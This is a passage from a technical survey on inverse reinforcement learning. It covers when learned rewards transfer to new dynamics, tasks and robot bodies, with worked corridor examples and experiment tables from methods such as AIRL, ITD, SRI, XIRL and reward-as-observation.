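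In the maze, the agent had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. New policies consistently reached the goal only with AIRL's state-only reward. Rewards that depended on both states and actions led the agent along the old path, which the wall now blocked. The same failure occurred in the corridor with swapped controls.

Several later groups found that AIRL's rewards transferred badly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared PPO, which learns only from the current policy's attempts, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses earlier ones. They tested three changes of maze, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best in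 all five tests, and performed nearly as well as training with SAC on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly.

This may explain why Ni and colleagues, who also used SAC, could not get AIRL to work. But f-IRL worked with SAC, so reusing old attempts is not a problem for reward learning in general. Zhang and colleagues attribute the trouble to a correction for old data that makes updates noisier. Their experiments are more convincing than this explanation, because SAC does not normally use that correction.

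### Random matrices and the dynamics condition

Zhang and colleagues also object that the chain condition is restrictive and hard to check, and propose another. Let P(s′ | s) be the probability that the demonstrator moves from s to s′, averaged over its actions. With |S| states, I the identity matrix and γ close to 1, they require

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, each of which measures how much the matrix stretches or shrinks one direction. Each row of P adds up to 1, so at least one singular value of P − I is always zero. We still need to check whether any others are zero.

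In practice nobody knows P, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random, with every distribution over next states equally likely. They prove that as the number of states grows, all the other singular values lie within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this, and the result still holds with a limited number of obstacles. They conclude that AIRL's transfer problems do not come from its requirements on the dynamics.

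That conclusion is too strong. A random P lets the agent jump from any state to almost any other, while a robot can reach only a few nearby states in one step. A worse problem is that averaging over actions removes the information about how their effects differ. The corridor with coin-tossing buttons satisfies the rank condition because the agent can wander from any cell to any other, but we can learn nothing about the reward from its behaviour. The condition actually tests whether the demonstrator's movements eventually settle into a single connected region.

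### Why there is no general guarantee

If the reward may depend on the next state, a learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that for any change in the dynamics, however small and even if it affects only one state, there are two rewards that produce the same behaviour before the change but rank the policies in opposite orders after it. This holds for exactly optimal demonstrators and for both noisy models.

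This happens because behaviour does not reveal how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. Suppose a step right from cell 3 succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Adding X to the reward for success and subtracting 4X from the reward for failure changes the average reward by 0.8X − 0.2 × 4X = 0, so the agent behaves as before. If the success rate rises to 81 per cent, the same adjustment changes the average by 0.81X − 0.19 × 4X = 0.05X. With X = −1,000, each attempt lowers the agent's expected reward by 50, and it never tries to reach cell 4.

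Skalse and Abate illustrate a larger change with a slippery grid whose opposite edges join up. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability ⅓. One reward might give 1 for all three moves. Another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left and give nothing for moving straight up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

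A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or through a stopover. Adding 90 to the reward for reaching the stopover and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the value of that route when γ = 0.9, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted to 90. When γ = 0.95, the loss is discounted only to 95, so the route is worth 5 less. Larger changes to the reward in the same ratio could outweigh any true advantage of the stopover.

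These results are consistent with AIRL's theorem, because AIRL considers fewer rewards. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator in a single environment, the possibilities are:

| The reward may depend on | Differences that behaviour leaves open | Does the reward work under all dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| state, action and next state | shaping, and how reward divides among outcomes | not in general |
| state and action | shaping averaged over the old next states | not in general |
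| state only, with informative dynamics | a constant | yes |

Skalse and Abate point out that a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. For example, the observer who ignored a person's liking for a coin's design concluded that heads was worth 100 more than tails. If the person then had to choose between two plain coins that land heads 60 and 50 per cent of the time, the observer would predict that the person would almost always choose the first, when the person would not care which coin they chose.

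### Learning from several environments

An observer who cannot assume that the reward depends only on the state can instead watch demonstrators with the same reward in two environments with different dynamics. In each environment, any two rewards that fit the behaviour differ by V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for some function V of the state. A wrong reward fits the behaviour in both environments only if its difference from the true reward has this form under both dynamics, possibly with a different V for each.

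Rolland and colleagues (2022) worked out when two environments leave only a constant undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state their condition as

rank [E − γT₁, E − γT₂] = 2|S| − 1.

Each of the two blocks has a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state. E copies the value of a state to each of its actions, and T₁ and T₂ average the values of the next states under the two dynamics. The condition holds if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that would be undetectable in both environments.

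The corridors with original and swapped controls meet this condition. Each gives the observer five equations for the ten unknown rewards, and one of the ten equations follows from the others. A noisy agent's behaviour with both sets of controls therefore determines the reward of each button in each cell up to a constant, even if the agent dislikes pressing one of the buttons. The observer has to see the actions, because the equations come from the probability that the agent presses each button.

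The condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what can go wrong otherwise, using an example with two states in which the demonstrator wants to be in the second state. In the first environment, actions don't affect which state comes next. In the second environment, a single action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but the demonstrator acts almost at random in both environments. With a finite record, the opposite reward, for being in the first state, can fit nearly as well as the true one. A policy trained on it does badly in a third environment where the agent has more control.

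They therefore measure how different the two environments are with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. Here the spaces contain the reward changes that each environment hides. Both spaces contain the constants, so the first angle is always zero, and the second angle, θ, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If the demonstrators' policies fall short of optimal by at most ε under the learned reward, a new policy's loss under any dynamics is at most

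ε / [c sin²(θ/2)],

where c depends on the environments and on the demonstrators' noise. For small angles, halving θ makes this limit four times as large.

The limit is far too loose to use as a safety margin. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator with σ = 1, γ = 0.9, two actions and rewards no larger than 1, just two of the factors in 1/c multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that they describe the worst case.

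The experiments showed the relation between the angle θ and transfer. Two demonstrators moved around a grid, one with a wind blowing it north and the other with a wind blowing it east. Stronger winds made θ larger, and the learned reward then worked better in a grid with a wind blowing south and in a windless grid where each button moved the agent in the direction another button used to.

They also prove that a reward learned in one environment works approximately in sufficiently similar ones. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, because the reward here is limited in size and does not depend on the next state. With these restrictions, the observer in the example of the step from cell 3 could not invent an X of −1,000 for success and an offsetting reward for failure.

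### Choosing where to watch

A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or position, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues therefore let the observer choose the dynamics for each demonstration. Their method requires recorded actions, a known noise level, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

For each environment, the program estimates how much a small change to the reward in each direction would alter the demonstrator's behaviour. The larger the effect, the more information the environment provides about that direction. The program adds up the information collected so far and picks the environment that would add the most relative to what it already has. For example, if it has 1 unit of information about the reward of cell 3 and 100 units about that of cell 4, it would pick an environment that adds 2 units about cell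 3 (a 200 per cent gain) over one that adds 10 units about cell 4 (a 10 per cent gain).

These estimates depend on the unknown reward, so the method first cycles through all the available environments until it has a reasonable guess of the reward. Villin and colleagues prove that after this warm-up, the loss of a new policy in any of these environments shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The loss shrinks faster than the error in the reward, which shrinks as 1/√n, because near the optimum the loss grows with the square of that error.

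The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate after it. In an environment outside this set, part of the loss may also remain even with more demonstrations, because it depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

In one experiment, the program had ten environments with 20 states each and collected 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues then tested the results under 1,000 new dynamics. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. "Evenly different" means that rewards transferred about equally poorly between all pairs of training environments. "Unevenly different" means that some pairs were much more alike than others.

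| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, seeing several of them mattered more than choosing which ones to see. Active choice helped most when some environments were nearly redundant. In both cases, IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions, so a learned reward does not always transfer better than a policy. The rewards here could depend on the action, which allows more of the kind of error seen with the swapped controls.

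With 100 random mazes to choose from, active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the proof does not cover this version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The program often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders evenly, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

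All these tests used small environments that the program could solve exactly. Villin and colleagues suggest using neural networks for larger ones, but have not tried it.

### Solving the old and new environments together

The observer may also have data from the environment where the new policy will run. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track before the learned policy drives in a city. The method needs states, actions and next states from both places. The city data can come from any policy, because the method uses them only to learn what the actions do there.

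Hao and colleagues solve two equations at once. The first recovers the reward from the track as GenPQR does, with one known average reward in each state. The second is the soft Bellman equation for the city, using that reward. The more obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the track first and then plan for it in the city, but any error in the reward then passes into the city's Q-values.

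Since the program has only samples, it cannot satisfy either equation exactly. It assigns weights to the remaining errors and searches for the solution that performs best under the least favourable weights. Solving both equations together makes the weights for the track depend on which parts of the reward matter in the city.

Hao and colleagues prove that this cancels the direct, first-order effect of errors in solving the track's equation. For an error of size 0.1, an effect proportional to the error is roughly 0.1, while one proportional to its square is roughly 0.01. Errors from estimating the track's dynamics and from the limited city data remain. The track data must also cover the states and actions that matter in the city. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the relative performance of the two approaches matched the theory.

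With unlimited data, both approaches give the same answer. The joint method therefore reduces estimation error but does not improve identifiability. If the user supplies a wrong average reward, both approaches converge to the wrong policy for the city.

### Averaging the rewards that remain

Sometimes the observer has only one environment and no grounds for a restriction that would single out one reward, but must still choose a policy for the new dynamics. In 2025, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli proposed using a reward centroid, the average of the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. Villin and colleagues cite their work as a way to choose rewards that are robust to ambiguity about the true reward. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its return under the centroid equals its average return over all the rewards in that part of the set. Planning for the centroid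 therefore gives the highest average return over those rewards.

In the corridor with an optimal agent, any reward from −9 to 1 for cell 3 is consistent with the observed walk when the observer knows the other rewards. If every value in this range is weighted equally, the centroid is −4. If the dynamics change so that crossing cell 3 takes two steps, entering the cell is worth −4 − 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 10 = 0.5 under the centroid, so the agent crosses. If crossing takes three steps, entering is worth −3.55, so the agent stays out. Staying out is the right decision for 63 per cent of the range, but if the true reward of cell 3 is zero, the agent misses a return of 7.29.

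## Using a learned reward for new tasks and new bodies

When only the dynamics change, the true reward stays the same. A new task has a different true reward, and the old one may provide no information about it. An observer who sees one agent walk to cell 4 of the corridor learns nothing about where another agent wants to be. A new body has different dynamics, often has different actions, and looks different on video. To reuse a learned reward, a method has to assume that the old and new cases have something in common. Even the video models that score unseen tasks need an instruction or a few keyframes to define each task.

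### Shared features with different weights

Drivers on the same road have different destinations and preferred speeds, but their rewards depend on much the same things. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, assume that every agent's reward is a weighted sum of shared features:

rₖ(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · wₖ.

Φ lists the features and wₖ holds the weights of agent k. Their method, inverse temporal-difference learning (ITD), finds both from recorded states and actions. The record has to identify which agent produced each trajectory, but it contains no rewards. ITD also learns each agent's successor features Ψₖ (the future totals of Φ), so that Ψₖ · wₖ is the agent's Q-function. Training alternates between two steps:

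1. Adjust Ψₖ and wₖ so that action probabilities proportional to exp(Ψₖ · wₖ) match agent k's recorded choices.
2. Adjust Φ and Ψₖ so that Φ(s, a) = Ψₖ(s, a) − γΨₖ(s′, a′) at each recorded step, where a′ is the next action.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning computes future totals from known features. ITD does the reverse.

Suppose one agent in the corridor walks left to cell 0 and stays there, while another walks right to cell 4 and stays. The two features count the steps that begin in cell 0 and in cell 4, with γ = 0.9. The left-walker's future total for cell 0 is 9 from cell 1 and 10 from cell 0. Step 2 therefore gives the correct feature values, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 in cell 1 and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 in cell 0.

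A new agent with its own weights can now reuse both policies. For each action, it calculates the value of taking that action and then following each demonstrator, and it chooses the action with the highest value. This is called generalised policy improvement. From cell 1, the future totals are:

| First step | Policy afterwards | Total for cell 0 | Total for cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left-walker | 9.00 | 0 |
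| left | right-walker | 0.90 | 5.90 |
| right | left-walker | 7.29 | 0 |
| right | right-walker | 0 | 7.29 |

Multiplying these totals by the weights of four new tasks gives:

| Weights for cells 0 and 4 | Highest value after left | Highest value after right | Agent's choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 9.00 | 7.29 | left | left |
| 1 and 2 | 12.71 | 14.58 | right | right |
| −1 and 1 | 5.00 | 7.29 | right | right |
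| −1 and −1 | −6.80 | −7.29 | left | right |

In the last task, the agent steps into a penalized cell, although it could avoid any penalty by pacing between cells 1 and 2. Neither demonstrator paced, so the calculation leaves that option out. Training a policy from scratch with the same features and weights would find it. Training from scratch would not help with a task that rewards cell 2, because no weights on these two features can represent that reward.

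Filos and colleagues prove that ITD recovers the features only up to scale and potential shaping. The new agent therefore has to fit its weights to rewards that it receives in the new task. They also bound the loss from reusing the demonstrators' policies. If the estimates are exact, the loss is at most

2φd/(1 − γ),

where d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest demonstrator's weights and φ is the largest size of the feature vector. For weights of 1 and 1 in the corridor, d and φ are both 1 and the limit is 20, although the actual loss is zero.

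They first tested the learned rewards on the original tasks by training new policies. Scores are shares of the return that training on the true reward achieves, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Driving round a roundabout | Collecting coins in a grid | Collecting fruit, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITD, new policy | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| GAIL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Copying the actions | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

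ITD's rewards were good for driving but poor for the game with images, where copying did slightly better.

The test on new tasks used the 7 × 7 coin grid. One demonstrator collected only red coins and another only green ones. In the first episode, the learner scored the maximum of 1.0 when both colours were good, 0.2 when one was good and the other bad, and −0.4 when both were bad. The low scores are expected because an agent rewarded only for red coins has no reason to avoid green ones. After one episode with rewards, the learner scored 1.0 on all four tasks, while an imitation method needed 100 episodes. However, the new tasks had the same grid, controls and coins as the old ones, and differed only in the weights on two demonstrated features.

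### A shared link between behaviour and reward

People with different goals may still act on them in similar ways. Suppose everyone in the corridor stops one cell short of where they want to be. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour will infer the wrong goal for each of them. A program trained on the behaviour and true rewards of enough people can learn to correct for this habit and then infer a new person's goal.

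Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, turn this idea into an ordinary prediction problem. Their method, SRI, trains on many tasks. For each task it needs recordings of behaviour, which may omit the actions, and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One network f condenses the recordings τ into a description of the task, and a second network g predicts the reward of any state s from that description. Training minimises the average of

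[g(s, f(τ)) − r(s)]².

SRI therefore still needs reward labels during training. It can do without them on the new task only because many similar tasks have already been labelled. The labels replace an assumed model of the demonstrator, so SRI does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, SRI predicts the average reward given the observed behaviour. If half the people in the training data stop one cell short of their goal and half stop exactly at it, someone who stops in cell 3 could want either cell 3 or cell 4, so SRI would give each cell half the reward. As with the reward centroid, planning for this average gives the highest expected return. The proof assumes that new people behave like those in the training data. Someone who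 always overshot by one cell would mislead SRI, however much training data it had.

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or carry an object to it. SRI trained on 1,280 tasks, each with up to 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states, or 12.8 million labels in total. In one test, the demonstrator gestured towards where the object should go but never picked it up. A score of 1 meant being at the goal throughout, and 0 meant getting no closer than at the start. Policies trained on SRI's rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for those trained on the true reward and zero or less for methods that imitate the demonstrator.

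A harder test had the arm circle a mirror image of the goal. The table shows how performance depended on the number of labels, with averages over 30 trials:

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Carrying an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

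When the labelled states did not cover everywhere a policy might go, some learned rewards had false peaks that the policy exploited. In the carrying task, fitting the large reward for success also tended to make the network less accurate on the smaller rewards for grasping, so some policies never grasped the object. Schwarzer and colleagues reduced this problem by gradually raising the share of carrying states in the training data from 5 to 20 per cent.

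The test tasks differed from the training tasks only in the position of the goal, which came from the same range. A version of the method that predicted this position directly and passed it to a ready-made controller scored 0.76 on carrying with only 80 training tasks. The comparison favours this version because the controller could already carry objects, but the result shows that little about each task was unknown. Schwarzer and colleagues expect SRI's rewards to be more useful if the dynamics later change, but they did not test this.

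SRI also did well on an earlier benchmark of grid worlds with biased demonstrators, including short-sighted and overconfident ones. Given each demonstrator's full policy, it matched or beat a method from Shah and colleagues (2019) that first learns a model of the demonstrator. Here too, the biases were the same in training and testing.

### A shared goal across different bodies

The end of a task can look much the same whichever body performs it. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses this similarity to learn rewards from videos of several bodies, without recorded actions. Its benchmark, X-MAGICAL, is a flat simulated world in which an agent must push three blocks into a marked zone. A long stick can sweep all three at once and takes 48 steps on average, whereas a gripper often moves one block at a time and takes 111.

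XIRL trains a network φ that turns each image into a list of 32 numbers. The training compares pairs of videos:

1. Take frame t of one video and compare its numbers with those of every frame in the other video.
2. Average the other video's frames, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−distance²), so that similar frames count most.
3. Match this average back to the first video in the same way, and calculate the average position μ of the frames it matches.
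4. Adjust the network to reduce (μ − t)².

If frame 4 leads back to frame 6 on average, the error is 4. To keep the error low, the network has to give similar numbers to corresponding stages of the two videos and different numbers to different stages. The program then averages the last frames of all the videos to get a goal g. The reward for a new image x is

r(x) = −‖φ(x) − g‖²/κ,

where κ sets the scale. The reward rises as the image comes to resemble a finished task.

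Zakka and colleagues trained the network on videos of three bodies and used the reward to train an agent with the fourth, repeating this with each body held out in turn. Agents learned faster with XIRL than with the other learned rewards and, in some cases, faster than with the simulator's own reward, which gave less guidance during the task. The researchers also learned a reward from videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm. These tests all used a new body but kept the task shown in the videos, and no physical robot learned from the reward.

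XIRL also assumes that every video ends in success. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) trained it on 600 videos of varying quality from three of the bodies, then tested it on a medium-length stick. The agent could not get any block close to the zone. Aligning the videos matches the ends of failed attempts with the ends of successful ones, and the learned reward did rise at the end of a failed attempt.

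Extra labels on the videos recovered much of the lost performance. In one method, a program supplied 5,000 comparisons between videos in place of a person. In another, the program sorted the videos into 18 groups by quality, and XIRL aligned videos only within each group. Both methods did far better than plain XIRL on the mixed videos, but worse than XIRL trained only on successes. A reward's accuracy on held-out videos was a poor predictor of how well the policy trained on it performed. The reward from the sorted videos ordered 71 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 75 per cent for plain XIRL, but trained a much better policy.

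Researchers later looked for other things that different bodies share. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) compared favourably with XIRL on both standard and more varied versions of the block task. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes two methods that track the object instead of the body. Human2Sim2Robot turns an object's path in a single human video into a reward for a simulated robot, and X-Sim also uses the object's motion as its training signal. Tracking the object makes sense for a task like carrying a mug, because the mug can follow the same path in a hand or a gripper.

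A method can also transfer something other than a reward. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) uses video to infer codes that stand in for the missing actions, and different robot bodies share these codes. A robot succeeded 48.6 per cent of the time on tasks it had seen only in videos of other robots, and almost never without those videos.

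### The reward as an observation

A reward can also be the input to a policy. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) trained policies that see only their recent rewards and actions. If an agent's reward in the corridor is minus its distance from cell 4, it can step right and check whether the reward goes up. It does not need to see the corridor, so the same policy works after someone repaints the walls or replaces the camera.

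This method solves a narrower problem than the others. Only the agent's observations may change, while the task, actions and dynamics have to stay the same. Byrd and colleagues also wrote the rewards by hand instead of learning them from transitions. The rewards have to vary throughout the environment, because a reward that appears only at the goal gives the policy no information before the agent reaches it.

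In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Byrd and colleagues changed the observations to images and used 100,000 labelled samples to train two estimators, one for the reward and one for the full state. Each estimator then supplied the input to a policy trained on the exact quantity. The table gives average returns:

| Policy's input | Exact values | Estimated from images |
|---|---|---|
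| Reward and past actions | 836 | 736 |
| State | 915 | 189 |
| Random actions | – | 193 |

The policy with the estimated state did no better than random actions. Byrd and colleagues attribute this to the reward being a single number, which is easier to estimate than the five that describe the state. The state also includes speeds, which a single image does not show, so part of the gap may depend on whether the estimator received one image at a time or several together. The reward-based policy still needed 100,000 reward labels from the new environment.

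Other tests moved a driving policy from a flat view of a racetrack to a three-dimensional one, and then to a simulated wheeled robot in scans of two real buildings. The policy worked in both settings without retraining. In the buildings, the program calculated the reward from the robot's position relative to a recorded route. A physical robot, which Byrd and colleagues have not tried, would therefore need a way to determine its position.

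A single number also gives less information about the state as the state becomes more complex. When the agent had to move a point to a target, the reward-based policy achieved 99 per cent of the best possible reward in one dimension but only 57 per cent in six, where a policy that saw the state still achieved 99 per cent. A learned reward would add a further risk, because this kind of policy depends on the reward at every step, even after training.
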